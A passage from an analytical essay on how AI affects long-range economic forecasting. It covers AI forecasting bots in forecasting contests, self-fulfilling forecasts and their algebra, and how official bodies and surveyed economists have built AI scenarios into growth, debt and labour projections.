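
A forecaster who counted ideas would expect useful results to double, when they actually rose by half or not at all. For drugs or new materials, the number of tests and the share that succeed are therefore better guides than the number of papers. Both measures could still change over ten or twenty years if robots run more experiments or simulations replace some of them. When computers can check results, as with proofs and many attacks on encryption, there may be no wait for testing, and forecasts based on the old pace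 could fail much sooner.

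## AI systems as forecasters, and how people react to forecasts

AI could make up for some of the unpredictability it causes, because AI systems have become good forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI won for the first time.

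Winning the Metaculus Cup is weak evidence of skill, because with many entrants and few questions, the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. Metaculus (2026) releases only about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal, with new ones each week over about four months.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

A separate Metaculus contest, FutureEval, gives a better comparison because teams of professionals and bots answer the same questions. A typical bot searches the news, asks one or more language models for a probability and combines the answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

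100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both are the probabilities given to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 49%, the bots score about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average for each season.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
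| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 0.26 points is far too small to show that the professionals were better, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time. That percentage implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could still be noticeably better or worse.

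The result also applies only to a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot.

According to Metaculus, the bots in the spring contest answered 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and chose the bot team by its results on the other questions, so a bot could not join the team by being lucky on the 99. The subjects ranged from health to geopolitics, but every question had an answer by May. One asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15.

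The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, using the institute's own test. On the test's scale, as Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone who gave the right answer a probability of 68.9% every time would match the superforecasters, with a Brier score of about 0.10.

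This comparison is less direct than the one at Metaculus. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

ForecastBench also gives entrants the current price on prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that no entry reliably beat that price, including the superforecasters' median forecast. An AI could therefore do well on those questions largely by copying the market. It would have few prices to copy when forecasting events in 2046, because few markets run that long.

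People on both sides of this argument have money at stake. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that an AI tied to market prices will move whenever the market overreacts to news. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, takes the opposite view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville thought in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 considered them close. The Metaculus results support the view that they are close, at least for questions about the next few months.

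### Predicting the results of experiments

Governments often need to know what difference a policy would make, which is harder than predicting an election. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of economic experiments. Vivalt gave the models experiment plans that economists had published before they had results, and asked for the treatment effects, meaning the difference each intervention would make compared with a control group. For example, the models had to predict how much certain pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something.

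Vivalt tested each model only on results that first became public after that model's reported knowledge cutoff. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, but the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested fairly only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The table gives its errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that errors on wages and test scores can be compared.

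| | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Predicting the average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an error of 0.053 standard deviations would be less than one point. But most interventions have small effects, so even a forecaster who always predicted zero would have had an average squared error of only 0.040, roughly twice the AI's.

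The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. For five of the six, the 80% intervals contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, was clearly overconfident, at 65%. Intervals tended to be wider where errors were larger, so the models had some ability to identify which results were hard to predict. A long-range forecaster needs the same ability to decide how much to widen an interval because of AI.

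Vivalt did not compare the models with human forecasters on these questions, so the study does not show that the models beat experts. Experiments with detailed plans may be unusually easy to predict, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer.

Experiments avoid much of what makes long-range forecasting difficult. A recession or a new technology affects both the people in a programme and those in the control group, so most of its effect cancels out when an economist compares the two groups. A forecast of the economy in 2046 has no control group, so it has to account for every recession and new technology that arrives before then.

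### Why skill over months does not establish skill over decades

Much short-range skill comes from knowing the present situation well, and that knowledge loses its value with time. Suppose unemployment has moved away from its usual level, and on average 70% of the gap remains after each year. Someone who knows today's rate exactly can then predict this share of the variation in unemployment *T* years ahead:

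0.7^(2*T*)

The share is 79% at four months, 49% at one year and less than 0.1% at ten years. A bot that reads every news report within minutes has an advantage over four months but not over ten years, when the forecast depends on whether the usual level of unemployment has shifted.

AI forecasters may be good at predicting such shifts too, but it would take decades to find out. Metaculus can run about 75 four-month seasons before one set of 25-year forecasts can be scored, and by then nobody will be using the models that made those forecasts.

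A quicker way would be to test AI on the past, for example by asking it in 2026 to forecast 2025 as if the year were still 2005. But the model has already read about 2025. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how leaked information about outcomes made early studies unreliable, including their finding that AI was nearly as accurate as superforecasters. Some studies asked about events that happened before the model's training data ended, so it could remember the answers. In others, the model's search tool returned documents written after the event. Newer tests avoid both problems by asking about events that have not happened yet, which is impractical for a 25-year forecast.

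A model can also gain an advantage without having seen any answers. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, acknowledges that models trained closer to the test dates have more news from that period in their training data, which may help them search for the right things. Vivalt's models recalled some results from papers that Vivalt had already excluded because their findings had come out early. They reported recalling no results from the papers in the study, though such reports may miss some of what a model has memorised.

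Researchers could train a model only on text written before 2000 and ask it about 2025. That would keep most knowledge of the outcomes from leaking into the test, but whoever wrote the questions would know what had happened. The model could infer from a question about how many people will own a smartphone that smartphones will matter. It would also have less text to learn from than today's models, so its score would be weak evidence of how well they forecast. Hundreds of questions would not give hundreds of independent tests, because the same financial crisis and pandemic affected many of the answers. AI changed the economy little for most of those years, so even an excellent score would not show that the model could forecast a period in which AI changes it a lot.

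### Where AI forecasters do worse

Planners would most like better forecasts of AI's own progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Errors in the same direction year after year suggest that forecasters expect too little change, although events with a 5% chance do happen and some experts doubt that AI is a special case.

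In their prompt, Metaculus tells its own forecasting bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible advice for a question that closes in three months, but in a twenty-year forecast it could lead a bot to underestimate AI's effects, much as a person would by extending the old trend.

AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, such as how large the federal debt will be if AI advances rapidly. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions.

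AI's main advantage is that it is cheap. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether interest rates rise or whether AI automates research, can combine in 1,024 ways. No human team would forecast all of them, but an AI could, and could repeat the work every month. According to Alexander, at least one company already does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test such forecasts on a strategy game, where researchers can replay the same history with one change.

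Even if these forecasts were no better than a person's, frequent updates would help. A utility that learns within a month that demand has shifted can still cancel a power station it has not begun to build, though updates help much less once it has spent the money.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

If AI forecasts become accurate enough for people to trust, people will act on them, and that can make the forecasts wrong. A forecast that a country will be short of electricians may lead more young people to enter the trade, making the shortage smaller than predicted. Harford adds that people often make predictions to shape the future, and finds it worrying that very powerful companies would control the most accurate ones.

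Two papers from 1954 proved that a correct public forecast exists even when people react to it, as long as their reaction is continuous and bounded. Continuous means that a slightly different forecast produces only a slightly different outcome, and bounded means that the outcome has to stay within fixed limits. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, considers farmers who grow more of a crop when they hear that its price will be high, which then lowers the price. *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by Herbert Simon, considers voters who hear a forecast and switch to the leading candidate, or to the one who is behind.

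For a single number the proof is short. Let *p* be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and *R*(*p*) the share the candidate gets after voters have reacted. Both must lie between 0 and 100. Now look at the difference

*R*(*p*) − *p*

A candidate's vote share must lie between 0% and 100%, so the actual share minus the forecast cannot be negative when the forecast is 0% or positive when it is 100%. If this difference changes continuously as the forecast goes from 0% to 100%, it must equal zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast is correct.

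The proof fails if the reaction has a jump. Suppose a forecast above 50% makes a candidate's supporters complacent, and enough stay home that the candidate gets 45%. At any forecast of 50% or less, they all turn out and the candidate gets 55%. No published number can then be right. Real voters would not all change their minds at the same figure, so it is usually reasonable to assume a continuous reaction.

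The proof also doesn't tell the forecaster which number to publish. That takes knowledge of how people will react. In the simplest case the outcome is

*y* = *a* + *bp*

where *a* is what would happen after a forecast of zero and *b* is the strength of the reaction. Let *y* be the shortage of electricians in 2036, in thousands, with *a* = 60 and *b* = −0.5 (invented figures). For every 10,000 missing electricians in the forecast, 5,000 extra people train. A forecast of 60 would bring the shortage down to 30 and so prove wrong. The correct forecast, *p*\*, has to equal its own outcome:

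*p*\* = *a* / (1 − *b*) = 60 / 1.5 = 40

If the forecaster publishes 40, then 20,000 extra people train and the shortage is 40,000.

### Correcting a forecast by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know *b* might publish a number, see what happens and publish the outcome as the next forecast. Each new forecast is then *a* + *b* times the old one. Since *p*\* = *a* + *bp*\*, subtracting one equation from the other gives

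new forecast − *p*\* = *b* × (old forecast − *p*\*)

so every round multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by *b*. With *b* = −0.5 the distance halves each time and changes sign. If *b* is below −1, the distance grows. With *b* = −1.5, for example, the correct forecast is 60/2.5 = 24, but a forecaster who starts at 30 moves further and further away from it.

| Round | Forecast if *b* = −0.5 | Outcome | Forecast if *b* = −1.5 | Outcome |
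|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 3.8 | 54.4 |

A correct forecast exists in both cases, as the 1954 papers would lead us to expect, but trial and error finds it only in the first. A more cautious forecaster could find it in the second by moving each new forecast only part of the way towards the last outcome. Moving halfway multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by −0.25 instead of −1.5, so after a first forecast of 30 and an outcome of 15, the next forecast would be 22.5.

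Neither method is much use for long-range forecasts, because each round lasts as long as the period being forecast. Four rounds of ten-year forecasts take forty years, and *a* and *b* are unlikely to stay the same for that long. The forecaster has to estimate the reaction in advance, perhaps from how many people apply for training in the first year or two.

### What happens if everyone asks the same AI

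The strength of the reaction depends on how many people act on the forecast and how strongly each responds. Suppose a quarter of school-leavers see the forecast for electricians, and *b* is −0.5 as a result. If AI advisers show the same forecast to three-quarters of them, and each responds as before, *b* becomes −1.5. If the forecaster does not notice the change and still publishes 40, the outcome is 60 − 1.5 × 40 = 0, meaning there is no shortage.

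The forecaster in this example knew exactly how large the shortage would have been without a forecast, and was wrong only about how many people would act on the forecast. AI could therefore make some long-range forecasts less reliable simply by making forecasts more popular. If many people's AI advisers also recommended switching careers at the same threshold, a very small change in the forecast near that threshold could change many people's decisions at once, and so produce a large change in the outcome.

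Some evidence suggests that people who ask the same model get similar answers. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 97%. People don't phrase their questions identically, though, and they use models from different companies. The makers of one bot in the Metaculus contest deliberately included a model whose forecasts were less correlated with the others', so different models can add some variety.

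Better AI might also solve the problem it creates by estimating how strongly people would react to its forecast and adjusting for that reaction, publishing 24 instead of 40. That estimate would require knowing how many people would see the forecast and what they were hearing from other AI systems, which would face the same difficulty.

Reactions can also make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a utility forecasts that data centres in its area will need a lot of power and builds power stations to supply them, and developers then come because power is available. Here *b* is positive. If *b* = 0.9 and *a* = 4, the correct forecast is again 40, but a utility that forecast 60 would see demand of 58. Its forecast would look accurate, although demand would have been only 40 if it had published the correct figure. Lee and colleagues list such self-fulfilling predictions among the open problems for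 AI forecasting.

The AI forecasting contests do not measure this kind of reaction. Most of their questions are about events that a bot's forecast can hardly affect, such as Tesla's deliveries, and the contests end within months. Without measuring *b*, we cannot tell whether AI would push reactions past the point where correction fails.

Researchers could begin to measure how AI forecasts affect career choices by giving randomly chosen school-leavers forecasts from different systems and recording who trains as an electrician. A small experiment would miss part of the effect, because participants wouldn't have to consider how others might react to the same forecast. A school-leaver whose whole class had read it might decide that the trade would soon be overcrowded.

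## How economists and official bodies have allowed for AI

Governments publish budget projections every year, so official forecasters have had to estimate AI's effect long before anyone can measure it fully. CBO assumed a small effect in its February 2026 baseline, with AI adding about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, as Lawder and Cowan (2026) reported for Reuters. By 2036, CBO projects that output will be 1% higher than it would have been without AI (Bove, 2026).

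This is close to Acemoglu's estimate and well below the OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 points. The choice matters politically because the Trump administration had argued that AI would raise productivity enough to justify lower interest rates. Administration officials expected the economy to grow by 3% to 4% in 2026, while CBO expected 2.2%, followed by about 1.8% a year.

AI also affects the baseline through investment and interest rates. According to Bove, CBO expects business investment to grow by 3.9% in 2026, largely because companies are building data centres and buying computers for them. CBO also expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because it expects productivity to grow faster than it did in that decade.

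CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law and warns that its projections are highly uncertain. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. At the top of that range, nominal GDP at the end of 2036 would be 32% higher than at the bottom.

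A 1% adjustment for AI is tiny compared with that. But if AI added 1.3 percentage points a year throughout the period instead of 0.1, and nothing else changed, average growth would move from the middle of the range to its upper edge. The range would then leave little room for other favorable surprises.

CBO also tests how its budget projections respond to changes in the economy. Its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four economic scenarios, each of which would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to the total deficit for 2027 to 2036. The largest increase is only 1.6% of the projected deficit of $24.4 trillion. Such tests help show which variables matter, but these four scenarios are all small departures from the baseline, and all of them increase the deficit.

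### A survey with three kinds of AI progress

The survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, is the most detailed attempt to find out what economists expect from AI. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average. The experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3% of those who received an invitation finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for experience and location.

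Participants forecast the American economy around 2030 and 2050, first considering all possibilities and then assuming that AI had reached a certain level by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios described what AI could do, and participants judged how widely companies would use it.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and it writes good literature reviews but rarely solves difficult research problems. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
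- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells, though these are improvements and not revolutions. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. No freelance programmer can outperform it, and it compresses years of research into months or days. Robots can work in any home and fix the plumbing.

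The table gives the economists' median answers. Growth is the yearly average over five years, and labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The 80% intervals run from the median answer for the 10th percentile to the median answer for the 90th.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
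| **Growth, 2025–2029** | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 80% interval | Not asked | Not asked | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.0% to 4.0% |
| **Growth, 2045–2049** | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% interval | Not asked | Not asked | 1.0% to 7.0% | 0.4% to 5.0% |
| **Participation, 2030** | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| 80% interval | Not asked | Not asked | 54.7% to 62.3% | 57.3% to 65.0% |
| **Participation, 2050** | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
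| 80% interval | Not asked | Not asked | 45.5% to 61.0% | 50.0% to 65.0% |

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal but the economy to change rather little. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, below the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973. To explain this, they mostly cited the decades that electricity, cars and computers took to affect productivity, but they also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

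The other groups gave similar overall forecasts but expected rapid AI progress to raise growth more. Under that scenario, the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. No group's median came near the 30% growth that some models of full automation produce.

There is reason to doubt these modest answers. The survey displayed charts of past growth beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept answers too close to past rates. Some economists may also have found it hard to take the rapid scenario seriously for eight hours. Economists have no record of accurate long-range growth forecasts, so their agreement on 2.5% does not show that the figure is accurate.

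The slow scenario is also out of date. It assumed that AI would rarely solve difficult problems by the end of 2030, but in November 2026 AI helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. Opinions had begun to shift before then. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Growth forecasts under each scenario hardly differed between the two surveys.

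### How far the economists are from official forecasts

Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecast of 2.5% for 2025 to 2029 with nine official and private forecasts. Eight were lower, ranging from 1.9% to 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was higher, at 2.8%. For the late 2040s, the two available forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%, so the gap between these and the economists' forecast widens to about a percentage point.

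Much of this gap remains when economists assume slow AI progress, so it should not be put down to AI alone. In the slow scenario, they still expect growth of 2.0% in the late 2040s. The pattern is clearer for labor force participation. CBO expects an average rate of 62.1% from 2046 to 2050, while the economists' overall forecast for 2050 is 58.3%. Under slow progress they expect 59.2%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap.

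Slow progress still includes some AI, so AI may account for somewhat more than that. But the economists and CBO probably also disagree about ageing, immigration and how long people will work. Even if CBO adopted a larger figure for AI, its forecast would still differ from theirs.

### Whether the overall interval fits the scenarios

A forecaster who gives separate answers for several scenarios should also give an overall interval wide enough to cover them. The law of total variance shows how wide. If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario, then

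Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the scenario. The second is the extra uncertainty from not knowing which scenario will happen, and it is larger when the scenarios' average outcomes differ more.

Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each economist's answers and mixed the curves together. The mixture includes disagreement between economists as well as each one's uncertainty, so its intervals are wider than those in the table. For growth in 2025 to 2029, the pooled 80% interval is 0.73% to 4.56% overall and 1.21% to 6.42% under rapid progress. The standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points overall, 1.98 under rapid progress, and 1.36 for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

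Rapid progress has a probability of 14%, which leaves 86% for the other two. Treating the medians as averages, growth is 3.30% with rapid progress and 2.33% without it. The overall variance should then be

0.86 × 1.36² + 0.14 × 1.98² + 0.86 × 0.14 × (3.30 − 2.33)² = 1.59 + 0.55 + 0.11 = 2.25

The square root is 1.50, which almost exactly matches the 1.49 in the survey.

This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody asked the economists how uncertain they were without rapid progress. Karger and colleagues calculated the 1.36 from each economist's other answers, assuming those answers were consistent. Depending on the question, up to about a fifth of economists gave inconsistent answers. Their overall interval was so narrow, or they considered the rapid scenario so likely, that the variance left for the other scenarios was negative. The researchers left them out of this analysis.

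A fairer check uses the typical economist's own intervals. On a bell curve, an 80% interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the overall interval of 1.0% to 4.0% implies a standard deviation of 1.17, and the rapid scenario's interval of 1.2% to 5.5% implies 1.68. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 1.0 for the slow and moderate scenarios, or an 80% interval of about 1.0% to 3.6%. That range is plausible, so the overall interval is consistent with the rapid scenario's.

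The interval of 1.0% to 4.0% is wide enough only because economists expect rapid AI progress to raise growth so little. If someone accepted the other figures, including the 14% probability of rapid progress, but expected such progress to bring growth of 8% instead of 3.3%, the overall standard deviation would have to be about 2.3, nearly twice as large, and the interval would be far too narrow. Doubling the probability of rapid progress to 28% would raise the pooled standard deviation only from 1.50 to 1.62. The uncertainty in a growth forecast should therefore depend much more on what rapid AI would do than on small changes in its probability.

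### What the economists disagree about

The same law can separate each economist's own uncertainty from the disagreements between economists. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 into four parts.

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| About which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

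By this measure, economists disagree roughly fifty times as much over growth in a given scenario as over which scenario will happen. The pattern is similar for the late 2040s. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 39.7% of the variance for participation in 2050, so economists are especially divided about how many people will still work then.

The figure in the bottom right corner is small because differences over the probability of rapid progress have little effect on expected growth. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Two economists at those points differ by 13 percentage points on the probability, but each expects rapid AI to raise growth by only about one point, so their expected growth rates differ by 0.13 points. Forecasts of growth under rapid progress varied more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

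This result contradicts Cunningham, who concluded from published growth estimates that people disagree mainly about AI and not about economics. Both findings could be right for the people studied, since few of the surveyed economists expected growth as fast as the highest estimates Cunningham compiled. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme views in the AI industry.

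The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which is a weakness for anyone interested in moderate AI. If one economist is sure of slow progress and another is sure of moderate progress, they disagree about AI, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. The error is probably small. If one economist gives the slow scenario 20% and the moderate one 70%, and another gives them 60% and 30%, their growth forecasts would differ by about 0.27 points. That would account for only about a twentieth of the disagreement within scenarios.

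A larger problem is that economists can disagree about growth for reasons unrelated to AI. If one expects a trade war and another a wave of immigration, the difference between their forecasts would count as disagreement within a scenario. The survey shows that differing views on the pace of AI account for little of the disagreement about growth, but not that all the rest is about AI's economic effects. The economists' written explanations suggest that much of it is. For example, they differed on how quickly companies would adopt AI and whether new jobs would replace the lost ones.

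### The missing interval for moderate AI

The economists' wider intervals for the rapid scenario are weak evidence about moderate AI, because that scenario is close to superhuman AI. The survey asked for only a single central forecast of growth under the moderate scenario, which is the relevant one here.

Still, the law of total variance sets an upper limit on the missing figure. The slow scenario makes up 45% of the combined slow and moderate probability, and the moderate scenario makes up 55%. If *s* and *m* are the standard deviations of growth in each,

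1.36² = 0.45*s*² + 0.55*m*² + 0.45 × 0.55 × (2.6 − 2.0)²

If growth is equally uncertain in both scenarios, *m* is 1.33. It reaches its maximum of 1.79 if there is no uncertainty in the slow scenario. Assuming that moderate AI makes growth at least as uncertain as slow AI does, the pooled 80% interval for growth under moderate AI would therefore be between 3.4 and 4.6 points wide. The survey does not show whether moderate progress adds nothing to the uncertainty, which would put the width at 3.4 points, or accounts for nearly all of it, which would put the width at 4.6.

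If the yearly variation is 2 points, as in the earlier example, booms and recessions alone give a five-year average a standard deviation of 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. The table shows the typical economist's uncertainty without rapid AI, calculated as before, with this ordinary variation removed.

| Standard deviation of average growth, in points | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Without rapid AI | 1.0 | 1.6 |
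| Booms and recessions | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Everything else | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The typical economist's forecast range for the late 2020s leaves hardly any room for surprises, whether from AI that falls short of the rapid scenario or from anything else. The range for the late 2040s is about three times as wide. Some of that width must allow for moderate AI, but population, wars and climate change also become harder to predict over twenty years. A future survey could separate the effect of AI from these other factors by asking economists for a range under each scenario, including one in which AI stopped improving today.

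The pooled figures may also understate the risk of very fast growth. Karger and colleagues counted any forecast above 10% as 10%, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating, and some experts had forecast growth well above that. The cap affects the rapid scenario most.

### Scenarios for the federal debt

Several groups have used scenarios to estimate how AI would affect the federal budget. The Budget Lab at Yale modelled a case in which moderate adoption of AI raises labour productivity by 2.5% a year. Fortune (2026) calls this figure the median expectation of surveyed economists. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave that figure for the moderate scenario, but their overall expectation for the late 2020s was 2.0%.

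Fortune reports that growth of 2.5% would slow and eventually reverse the rise in debt as a share of GDP, unless the government spent heavily on workers who lost their jobs to AI. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) gives a slightly less optimistic account of the same modelling, in which debt levels off in the best scenario, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment.

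*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) combines faster productivity growth with greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. Its four scenarios range from broad productivity gains to major, permanent job losses. Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI would affect taxes and spending.

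Scenarios suit this problem because AI would change several things at once. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect labour's share of output in 2050 to be 50% in their overall forecast and 45% if AI progress is rapid. Their growth forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 would be about 25% larger with rapid progress than in the overall forecast. If those shares applied to the whole economy, workers' total income would be 13% higher and income from capital 38% higher. A baseline with a separate interval for each variable would not show that high growth and a low labour share tend to occur together, which a treasury that taxes mostly wages needs to know.

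### What a single baseline is good for

CBO has good reasons to keep a single baseline. Congress uses the baseline to compare the costs of proposed laws, which would be harder if every bill had three cost estimates. Legislators would also be tempted to choose whichever scenario made their own bill look cheapest.

An error in the baseline matters much less for comparing bills than for projecting the deficit. Suppose AI makes all taxable income 8% higher than CBO expects. A tax cut that CBO estimated at $100 billion would then cost about $108 billion, still more than one it estimated at $90 billion. The deficit is far more sensitive because it is the difference between two large amounts. CBO projects that in 2036 the government will collect 17.8% of GDP and spend 24.4%. If revenue were 8% higher and spending stayed the same in dollars, the deficit would shrink by about a fifth.

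The middle of the range can also be a poor basis for planning. If AI will either affect few jobs or eliminate many quickly, a plan for moderate job losses will provide too much support in the first case and too little in the second. An interval around the baseline would show planners that large errors are possible, but they would still have to work out what the economy would look like at each end.

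Scenarios have faults too. Readers often take the middle one as the forecast, even if it isn't meant as one. Added detail can make a scenario seem more probable because it is easier to picture, although each detail makes it less likely to come true in full. Scenarios also combine developments that may not happen together. Karger and colleagues' moderate scenario includes both good software and good robots. When people departed from the descriptions, they usually assumed faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics, which is close to what has happened so far.

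Scenarios without probabilities also give little help with decisions that depend on how likely each scenario is. If debt falls in one scenario and soars in another, a finance ministry cannot tell how much to save. Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios are useful for testing which policies would fail under which conditions, but a ministry would have to assign its own probabilities to them before using them to set a budget.

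Official bodies could avoid most of these problems by publishing the baseline along with a few conditional forecasts, each with an interval and a probability. Readers who disagreed with the probabilities could substitute their own. For instance, someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance can use the economists' answers to calculate average growth of 2.8% in the late 2020s, with a pooled standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. CBO would not have to endorse that 50%, and could revise its own probabilities each year without rebuilding its model of the economy.

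### Decisions that need only a rough forecast

Even a very uncertain forecast can settle a decision, if the decision would be the same across the whole range of reasonable probabilities. Suppose a state can pay $1 billion to keep a retraining service ready for a sudden loss of office jobs. If rapid AI arrives and the state has nothing ready, it loses an extra $20 billion (both figures are invented). The service is worth paying for if the probability of rapid AI is above

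1/20 = 5%

The average probability was 12.6% among superforecasters, 14.0% among economists, 16.1% among AI experts and 18.1% among the public. All four groups should therefore pay for the service, so the state doesn't need to find out which of them is right. If the extra loss were only $7 billion, the threshold would be 14.3%. Superforecasters and economists would then turn down the service while the other two groups would pay for it, so a better forecast would be worth having.

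The loss is hard to estimate. In the survey, 71.8% of economists supported more help with retraining, and they expected it to raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point. But several warned that rapid AI could overwhelm such programmes, because jobs might disappear faster than people could learn new ones. If retraining fails in the scenario it is meant for, keeping the service ready saves much less than $20 billion, and the threshold rises.

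Governments can also write rules that respond to what happens, so that less depends on the forecast. For example, a law could automatically extend support for displaced workers once unemployment passed 8%, and it would cost almost nothing if AI destroyed few jobs. But lawmakers would still have to predict which statistic would reflect the problem. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050, because people who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. They expect labor force participation to fall to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the missing workers to AI. With unemployment at 6%, the law would not extend support to those 10 million people.
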